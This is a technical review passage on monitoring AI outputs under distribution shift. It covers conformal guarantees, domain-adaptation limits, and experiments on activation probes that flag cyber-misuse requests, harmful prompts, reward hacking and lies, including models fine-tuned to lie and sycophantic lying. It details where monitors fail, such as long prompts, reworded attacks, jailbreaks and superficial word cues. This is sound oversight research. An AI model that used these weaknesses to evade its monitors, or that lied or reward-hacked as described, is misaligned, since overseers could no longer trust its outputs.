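A more general bound, from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allows every calibration example to come from a different distribution. For independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most

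2 × (sum of the distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new one's) / (n + 1).

The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps a calibration example with the new one, which disturbs two positions. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is a coin toss whose chance of heads alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. The distributions of any two tosses differ by at most 2ε in total variation, so coverage falls by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01 and a target of 90%, coverage is at least 86%. A long sequence of such tosses is still easy to tell apart from any exchangeable sequence, so the bound can be useful even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable.

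Barber and colleagues also show that only the distribution of the scores matters, not that of the raw data. A new scanner might make every image slightly brighter, so that the distance between the old and new images is close to 1. If the scores are unaffected, coverage doesn't fall. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is based only on events of the form "the score is at most t". In one example, the total variation bound on the coverage loss is 2, which is meaningless for a probability, while the tighter bound still makes it possible to construct intervals with 90% coverage in large samples.

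These bounds are for coverage, and the equivalent bounds for the FDR are much weaker. If the old and new distributions of score and alignment are at distance d, the probability H(t) that an output is misaligned and scores above the cut-off can rise by at most d. In large samples, the FDR is then at most about α + d/S(t), where S(t) is the share of new outputs that the hospital trusts. With d = 0.05, the FDR could rise by 10 percentage points if the hospital trusts half of its reports, and by 50 if it trusts a tenth of them. A small shift can therefore raise the FDR substantially if it is concentrated in the few reports that the hospital trusts.

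Barber and colleagues also use weights, but instead of estimating them, they fix them in advance to favour recent data. An example that is k steps old gets weight ρ^k, for some ρ below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). On Australian electricity data with a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and weights with ρ = 0.99 raised this to 89.0%, with slightly wider intervals. On the same data in random order, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which suggests that drift caused the shortfall.

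A model update is an abrupt change, for which their bound on the loss is ρ^k when k labelled examples have arrived since the change. With ρ = 0.99, this is 37 percentage points after 100 examples and about 5 after 300. If the hospital knows the date of the update, it does better to discard everything older, because 100 fresh labels alone restore the full guarantee. Decaying weights are mainly useful when a vendor changes f without announcing it. (Calibrating for the worst of several known serving configurations is another option, covered below with the measurements of stale calibration.)

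All these bounds depend on a distance that the hospital generally can't measure without new labels, because it concerns scores and true answers together. Correia and Louizos partly avoid this problem for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible labels, which the hospital can compute for unlabelled scans. This gives an upper bound on the loss of coverage averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%, though they note that the bound may be loose. Two approximations worked well in their experiments but don't have the same guarantee.

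### The error of the predictor itself

The results so far keep g's scores as they are and ask whether the threshold is still valid. A different line of theory asks how often g will be wrong on the new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, treat g as a yes-or-no rule chosen from a family of rules, such as all logistic regressions on the same features with a cut-off. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

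error_new(g) ≤ error_old(g) + d/2 + λ.

Two rules in the family may disagree on a different share of the old inputs than of the new inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single rule in the family can achieve.

The proof compares g with this best joint rule, h. On the new data, g's error is at most h's error plus the share of inputs on which g and h disagree. That share is at most d/2 higher than on the old data, where it is at most g's error plus h's error. So g's error on the new data is at most its error on the old data plus d/2 plus λ, the sum of h's errors on the two datasets.

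If g is wrong on 15% of old outputs, d/2 is 0.05 and λ is 0.08, the error on new outputs is at most 28%. The hospital can measure g's error on old outputs with its old labels, and it can estimate d from unlabelled outputs by testing how well a classifier separates old from new. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when adaptation is worth attempting, but the hospital can't estimate λ without labels from the new data.

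After a model change, λ may be the only term that matters. If g takes only the scan as input, its inputs are unchanged and d is exactly zero. Any harm from the change then appears only in λ, because a rule that predicts the old model's mistakes may predict the new model's poorly. If g uses features of the output, d may reflect that the new f produces different features, but not that the same features now mean something else.

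The sampling term is also large at realistic sample sizes. It is about 0.57 for a logistic regression on nine features, with 10,000 unlabelled outputs from each model and 95% confidence. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for certifying a particular g.

Even a low error rate would not establish that the hospital can trust the selected reports. In the invented example, the rule "trust reports at 0.8" is wrong on 40 of 200 reports from the old f, because it trusts 20 misaligned reports and rejects 20 aligned ones. It is also wrong on 40 of 200 reports from the new f, where it trusts 32 misaligned reports and rejects 8 aligned ones. The error rate is 20% in both cases, but the trusted reports from the new f are much less reliable.

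### What no method can guarantee without new labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can avoid the λ term in general, however it uses the unlabelled data. The theorem covers families of rules with limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) on an infinite set of inputs. For any algorithm that receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, in any amounts, there are cases where covariate shift holds and d is arbitrarily small, but the algorithm still has an error of at least 50% on the new data with probability at least one half. A companion theorem shows, for a broad class of rule families, that covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee a low error on the new data either if d is large.

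The proof uses inputs on a line. The old inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny distance and all have the label 0. The new inputs lie at the even multiples in between, so simple rules can hardly tell the two sets apart. In one world the new inputs all have the label 0, and in another they all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no input occurs in both datasets, so none can change its label. The algorithm receives the same data in either world, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%.

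This does not contradict the guarantee for weighted p-values, which requires that every new input could have appeared in the old data. But it shows that when inputs never repeat, as with X-rays, the covariate shift assumption is compatible with any set of labels on the new scans, unless similar scans also have similar chances of alignment.

The same paper gives two tasks that have the same labelled old data and the same unlabelled new data. Reweighting the training data reduces the error on the new data from 100% to 0 in the first task, but raises it from 0 to 100% in the second. Covariate shift holds only in the first task, and an algorithm cannot determine from the available data which task it faces.

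*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for prediction sets that must cover each class separately. With 90% coverage, for example, at least 90% of the scans that show pneumonia must receive a set that includes "pneumonia". The theorem keeps the scoring function fixed and assumes that the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled one are fully known. It does not restrict how the new labels relate to the new scans.

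Suppose some new scans have dense shadows and others have faint ones. One threshold covers 90% of the dense shadows, but the faint ones all have "pneumonia" scores that exceed it by at least a fixed margin. In one case only the dense shadows are pneumonia, and in the other the faint ones are too. The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, but the second needs a higher threshold. A rule that uses no new labels returns the same sets in both. If it covers every class in both cases, it must often include "pneumonia" in the sets for faint shadows, which makes its sets larger on average than necessary in the first case.

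A rule that returns every label always covers the truth, so the theorem rules out only efficient coverage. It still allows methods that assume covariate shift or another known relation between old and new data. The danger it describes is realistic in radiology, where Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that hospitals use "pneumonia" to mean different things.

Han and colleagues found that old labels helped in some experiments but not in others. They set a 90% coverage target and moved an action-recognition model to a dataset recorded with a different sensor. Overall coverage was about 50%, and coverage of the worst of five classes was close to zero. Setting a separate threshold for each class from the old labels made almost no difference. On corrupted photographs, the same step raised the worst class's coverage from 39% to 67%. It was not possible to tell in advance from the thresholds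 alone whether this step would help.

New labels remove the ambiguity, and the number needed depends on the precision required. A hospital that labels a fixed number of examples per class needs a total proportional to K log K / ε² to bring the thresholds of all K classes within ε of their correct values, at a given confidence level. No method of this kind can improve on that rate in the worst case. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the team's procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can set any useful thresholds. With two classes, such as aligned and misaligned, it needs at least 42 per class.

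Some limits remain even with unlimited labels. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many outputs any method must withhold when f makes too many mistakes. Let μ be the share of f's outputs that are wrong on the new data, and suppose the hospital trusts a share p of them, with at most a share α of those wrong. Even if every withheld output is wrong, μ can be at most αp + (1 − p). The hospital must therefore withhold at least

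(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the outputs. If half the outputs are wrong and the target is 10%, this is 44%. Only a perfect ranking can achieve the minimum, so a real g will have to withhold more.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in 16 combinations of tasks and models. In 14 of them, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target. Across all 16, between 40% and 84% of the outputs on the new dataset were wrong, so the minimum share that any method had to withhold to meet the target ranged from 33% to 82%. Kotte argues that reweighting therefore could not have helped. Reweighting could not have lowered that minimum, but the old thresholds missed the target because they released too many outputs, and correct weights, had they existed, could have met it by withholding more.

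Kotte also shows that if the hospital learns whether a report was right only when it releases that report, and the data can shift in any way at any time, no method that ever releases a report can guarantee that the error among released reports stays below the target throughout. The hospital must release a report before it can find out whether reports of that kind have become unreliable. Online adjustment of the threshold (discussed below under recalibration) has the same weakness, and in Kotte's tests it also missed the target in 14 of the 16 combinations at every step size tried. A monitor that received labels for both released and withheld outputs met the target in all 16. A hospital that wants protection against arbitrary shifts therefore has to check some of the reports it withholds.

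## Experiments that keep the model and change the data

The theory does not determine how much accuracy a real predictor loses when the data change. Most recent experiments that keep f fixed test probes, and several of these probes classify the prompt instead of f's output, for example by flagging requests for help with a cyberattack. Classifying prompts differs from predicting whether an X-ray report is correct, but the transfer problem is the same.

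A probe can fail on new data because its training examples were too similar, because some word or phrase happened to correlate with the label, because the new inputs are much longer than the training examples, or because there were too few labels. The experiments separate some of these explanations better than others.

### Long prompts dilute a short signal

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of probes that flag cyber-misuse requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests informed the probes that Google now uses in its products. Detecting misuse is hard because legitimate security work, and even ordinary programming, can look like misuse. A second language model could check every prompt, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little cost because it reuses activations that Gemini already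 computes.

The team trained most of its probes on short prompts only. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the activations for a full set of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the training hardware. Training on them cost 22 times as much. The team also kept several other kinds of data out of training, to see how the probes would cope with them:

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
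|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts that contain an attack request | No | No | Yes |
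| Known jailbreaks (wordings meant to evade safeguards) | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests that a language model has reworded | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. Even the ordinary short prompts came from one Google product for training and another for validation and testing. Of these, the test prompts were all about coding, while the validation prompts were not.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. It missed 13.7% of the short attack requests and 99.1% of the long ones.

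Averaging the token scores explains most of this. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +4 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt contains 5 other tokens, the average is (80 − 5) / 25 = 3, and the probe flags it. With 80 other tokens, the average is 0, and the probe doesn't flag it. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, roughly the length of the team's long prompts, the average is (80 − 900,000) / 900,020, or almost −1, even though the request's own tokens still score +4 each.

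An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights trained to make suspicious tokens count for more, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If each of the request's 20 tokens has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request makes up 98% of the total weight among 500 ordinary tokens but only 2% among 900,000, where the average falls to about −0.9. The team's attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

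Another option is to use the highest token score in the prompt. Adding tokens can raise this score but never lower it. If one ordinary token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens. A probe of this type caught all the long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts.

The probe the team selected for further experiments combines the two ideas. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. In the example, a window inside the request averages +4 however long the prompt is. A single stray token usually has less effect than it would on a plain maximum, because the average also includes its neighbours.

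| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, average over the prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
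| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The windowed probe succeeded without training on long prompts, which is good evidence that the earlier probes failed because of how they combined the token scores rather than because they needed more labels or more varied ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost more.

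The overall error is a weighted average over the test data. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the most weight because real attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues give the weights as 50 for these false alarms, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but their published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the windowed probe's overall error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%. They also write that a variant of the windowed probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results Flash has the lower overall error (2.0% against 2.5%). It's safer to conclude that the best probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

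Validation data without the relevant shifts are a poor guide to which probe will transfer. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one of each type with the lowest validation error. Often, another of the 100 did much better on the test data. The team suggests that a better mix of validation data might narrow this gap.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

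The team also combined the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade treats prompts with very low probe scores as harmless, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its inference cost.

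A cascade can improve on both of its parts because they make different mistakes. Flash raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless short security questions, compared with 7% for the windowed probe, but it missed half as many of the reworded attacks. But a cascade protects against a data shift only if the probe gives the shifted inputs intermediate scores. In the example above, the simple averaging probe gives the long attack a score of almost −1, the same as for ordinary code, so the cascade would not pass it to Flash.

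The windowed probe still missed 42% of the reworded attack requests and 26% of the multi-turn attack conversations, even though the training data included multi-turn attacks. No classifier was best on every kind of data. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their main study covers one domain and monitors only prompts, so the windowed probe needs testing on a model's answers.

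### Words that accompany the label

Even on short new prompts, a probe can fail because it has learned something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each probe, they used harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful requests from one of two other collections, with at most 500 prompts from each. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on unseen prompts from the same collections.

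The probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes trained on harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval flagged 10.5% to 43.4%, while those trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 15.2%. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in a new harmless collection, so they mostly erred by treating unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

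Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes relied on superficial patterns, so they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy on unseen prompts from the same collections was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Because this classifier scores almost as well as the probes, a high score on these collections is not evidence that a probe has learned anything deeper than superficial patterns, though the result doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

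The team got more direct evidence by having GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts to remove the phrasing typical of the harmful collections, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Some false alarms in the first step may be due to odd sentences, because the instructions asked for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words. But the probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of ordinary harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

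When asked whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both old and new collections. The information was therefore available in some form, but the probes had not learned to use it. Changing the type of classifier or the layer made little difference. Probes on the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on the original collections, so they did not need a sophisticated representation of harm to do well there.

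### What a text-only baseline shows

The naive Bayes classifier is a text-only baseline, trained on the same labels as the probe but with only the words of the prompt as input. If it matches the probe, the test can't show that the activations add anything. If the probe does clearly better, it is using information that the baseline's word counts don't capture.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) made this comparison on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to defeat word counting. It includes pairs of prompts with the same alarming words, one harmless and one harmful. The text-only classifiers used TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. A logistic regression then learned how strongly each word predicts harm. Other versions used pairs of words or short sequences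 of characters. The probes used the same type of classifier, logistic regression, but took activations as input instead of counts.

A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier on one dataset can largely disappear on another. On held-out groups of XSTest prompts, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73, while probes on four models reached 0.88 to 0.93, so the probes clearly detected more than alarming words. Tsatsos then tested both kinds of classifier, without further training, on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate collection. The text-only AUC fell to 0.64, and the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.03, which may be just noise.

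The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts, and at that setting the four probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. The probe on Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had an AUC of 0.84 on the new prompts but caught only 34% of the harmful ones, because harmful prompts in the new collection generally got lower scores. (Harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous are a separate difficulty, which comes up again with changes of model.)

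Wang and colleagues used a fixed threshold, and each of their new collections contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. Their results are therefore hit rates, which are weak evidence of how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Some of the probes that failed might have ranked the new prompts tolerably well and needed only a new threshold, which takes far fewer labels to set than a new probe takes to train.

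### Probes trained on synthetic examples

Other probes have transferred well. Bergen and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Tsatsos reports that their probes, trained on synthetic examples, transferred to evaluation environments that were not in the training data.

Their probes use a difference of means, which is the difference between the average activations on examples of reward hacking and on honest examples. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new example's score is how far its activations lie along it. Features that are equally common in both sets cancel out in the subtraction, but features that happen to accompany one label remain, so it helps if the two sets differ as little as possible apart from the label.

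Synthetic data make this kind of matching easier but not automatic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that flag conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. When the team asked GPT-4o directly for training examples, the examples relied too much on specific words, so the team had it generate a diverse set of situations first. The team then tested the probes on external datasets, which included real conversations and software tool use. Two of these datasets had no development examples, so the team could not tune the probes to them. Kramár and colleagues cite this work as evidence that probes can detect high-stakes conversations reliably.

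The contrast with Wang and colleagues' probes doesn't establish that synthetic training data explain the success, because the probes also detect different things (reward hacking, high stakes and harmful requests) and use different models and test data. A fair comparison would train probes for the same property on matched and unmatched examples and test both on the same new data.

### Truth across datasets

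A truth probe estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true, which makes it closer to an alignment predictor for correctness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probes transfer between kinds of truth. It used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Most types had about 1,200 statements, half of them true. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type also worked well on the other four.

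The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, the team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, that counted as a lie. In the other dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe that responded only to factual truth would get these labels backwards. When a probe was trained on this second dataset, its AUC on the five ordinary types was only 0.28, well below chance. This resembles concept shift, since the relation between a statement's truth and its label has reversed.

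Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a measure of similarity between two probes. If w_A is the weight vector of the probe to be transferred, w_B that of a probe trained on the new data, and Σ the covariance of the activations on the new data, the similarity is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

Across pairs of datasets, the formula explained 98% of the variation in AUC, while the ordinary cosine between the weight vectors explained only 56%. A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the whole expression is their correlation. A probe therefore transfers well when it scores the new examples much as a probe trained on them would. The formula helps explain past failures but is less useful for forecasting, because training the second probe requires labels from the new data.

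Other results on truth probes are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though usually better with "and". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks, and that the directions they find for different tasks are unrelated. It concludes that there is no universal signal for truth. Ying and colleagues disagree with this inference, because a probe trained on one task may miss a general direction even if one exists. When they trained a probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

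### Lies on request and lies from training

In lie detection, it is also hard to establish when a model is lying. A model that makes a false statement may believe it, or may have learned to repeat it without any belief either way. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to keep secrets and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned the secret. One model reasoned that the user was female and chose its French grammar accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

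The team trained each detector anew on each of these models, using prompts that told the model to be honest or to lie. They then tested the detector on the same model's trained lies. The model therefore stayed the same between training and testing, but the lies in the test came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. They compared three detectors that read activations or output probabilities:

- The Apollo probe averages a score over the answer. Its training data are pre-written true statements, which the model processes under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
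- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance. The figures for prompted lies come from the models before fine-tuning, tested on a separate set of trivia questions.

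| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time (AUC 0.75). Much of the loss came from the threshold, which the team had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers to Alpaca prompts, and which did not suit the new questions.

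A control experiment helps separate the effect of the lie's subject from the effect of fine-tuning by using an ordinary Qwen model, prompted to keep the secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe was also at chance here, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.68, so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, with an AUC of at least 0.90, so its losses on the trained lies probably came from the fine-tuning. It isn't clear why it did better than the Apollo probe on the new lies, because the experiment changed two things at once. The Did-You-Lie probe uses a follow-up question, and it is trained on answers that the model wrote itself, while the Apollo probe is trained on text that others wrote.

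A fourth detector was a language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. It did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the team had used the written reasoning to verify the secrets, which favours a detector that can read it.

Flawed labels and thresholds also affect earlier results. Detectors like the first and third had near-chance accuracy in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one part of it, and the model's judgments differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. They also re-examined the original study of the Apollo probe, which had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. The study's released code calculated the threshold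 from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the correct calculation, the probe caught 73% of the lies in one of the main tests.

### Variety and number of labels

Two results support labelling some examples of the data that the predictor will face. Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every dataset, but its training data included examples from each, so it wasn't tested on unseen kinds of lying. Kramár and colleagues showed that adding long prompts to the training data helps with long prompts. These results don't establish that varied training data in general prepare a probe for data that no one anticipated.

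Cooney and colleagues came closer to testing this. They retrained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of examples from another study and tested it on prompted lies from 32 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied widely between models: accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of labels. Tsatsos used 450 training prompts, Wang and colleagues up to 500 from each collection, and Ying and colleagues about 1,200 statements for most types of truth. The studies also differ in what their probes detect and in how far the new data are from the old, so comparing their results can't show how much an extra hundred labels would help. To find out, someone would have to vary the number of labels and the data sources one at a time.

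The sources may matter more, because Wang and colleagues' probes were already almost perfect on the collections they were trained on. If one phrasing identifies nearly all the harmful prompts in a collection, another 500 prompts from that collection will mostly have the same phrasing, and a probe that relies on it will still look accurate. A smaller number of harmless prompts with that phrasing would expose the mistake, but how many it would take to correct the probe is unknown.

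## Experiments that change the model under a predictor that reads activations

A probe that works on new prompts can still fail when the vendor replaces f, because the new model may compute different activations for the same prompt. Several recent experiments test this by training a probe on one model and applying it to another. In most of them, when the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, the probe still ranks prompts about as well as before, but its threshold is less reliable.

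### Why an update can break a probe

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, one for each coordinate (position) in x, and b is a constant. Suppose a model has only two coordinates, the first is high for harmful prompts, and the probe's weights are (1, 0). If a new model represents harmfulness in the second coordinate instead, the probe still scores prompts by the first, which may now be unrelated to harm. Its AUC would then be about 0.5, even if the new model separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

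Activations have no shared meaning across separately trained networks, but fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so each coordinate initially means what it did before. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some evidence that much of this shared format survives fine-tuning. In two model families, Laubrock joined the lower layers of a base model (one trained only to predict text) to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, and passed the activations across unchanged. All the combined models produced fluent text, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had scrambled the coordinates. But fluent text doesn't show that the single direction a probe depends on stayed in place.

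Some kinds of training change a model's activations much more than others. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts before and after training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The average similarity was at least 0.9998 for models trained further by reinforcement learning alone. For distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger model, it was between 0.79 and 0.96, or angles of about 38° and 16°. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed so little that a probe working on them would have been weak evidence of transfer.

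### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

The main study, by Tsatsos, used probes that detect harmful requests. These are the same probes that did worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest when the model stayed the same. Tsatsos trained them on activations from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. The other was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's developer.

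Each probe read the activations of a single layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos applied the probes to the successor without changing anything, including the means and standard deviations used to rescale the activations. The rotation in the table is an angle, explained below.

| Base model (AUC on XSTest) | Successor | Rotation | Change in AUC, XSTest | Change in AUC, OR-Bench |
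|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
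| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The largest loss in the table is 0.015, and most of the changes are gains. The XSTest figures are uncertain because they average over only eight groups of prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. The OR-Bench figures come from almost 2,000 separate prompts, and their intervals rule out a loss of more than 0.026 for any of the eight successors.

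Retraining the probes on the successor models would usually have helped a little, even where the transferred probes' AUC was no lower than before the update. On XSTest, the retrained probes had AUCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones. On OR-Bench, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.06, with the largest gains on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

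Tsatsos also cites Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), who found that linear probes trained on base models often transfer to instruction-tuned versions. The result for distilled models is newer and comes from a single distillation recipe.

### Why a rotation need not reduce accuracy

A model's safety direction is the difference between its average activation on unsafe prompts and on safe ones. Tsatsos measured an angle of 17° to 35° between each base model's safety direction and its successor's, after putting both on the same scale.

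This change is smaller than it may sound, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

The two-coordinate example shows how a direction can rotate without affecting the probe. Suppose the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (2, 0) in the old model and by (2, 1.15) in the new one. The direction has rotated by 30° because the new model also represents harm in the second coordinate. The probe with weights (1, 0) measures a difference of 2 in both models. If the spread of the scores is also unchanged, so is the AUC. A probe trained on the new model could use both coordinates and measure a difference of about 2.31. The old probe captures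 87% of that difference (2/2.31), which may be why the successors' own probes usually did better.

If the difference keeps its length as it rotates, the old probe does lose accuracy, but not much. The loss is easiest to calculate with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of two classes divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread,

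d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.5, and values of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to about 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Rotating the difference by an angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ, which is 0.87 for 30°. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 has a d′ of 1.81, which would fall to 1.57, for an AUC of 0.87.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the d′ of the models' own probes, compared with 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This is probably because a probe's weights don't point exactly along the safety direction, so part of the rotation can be at right angles to the weights, where it doesn't affect the score. Tsatsos treats the result as exploratory because it rests on four model families and the instruction-tuned models did not show it consistently.

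The rotation angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. XSTest AUC changed by +0.027 and +0.006 for the two smallest rotations, and by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the four largest. Tsatsos recommends testing the probe directly on the new model, which requires some labelled prompts.

### False alarms at the old threshold

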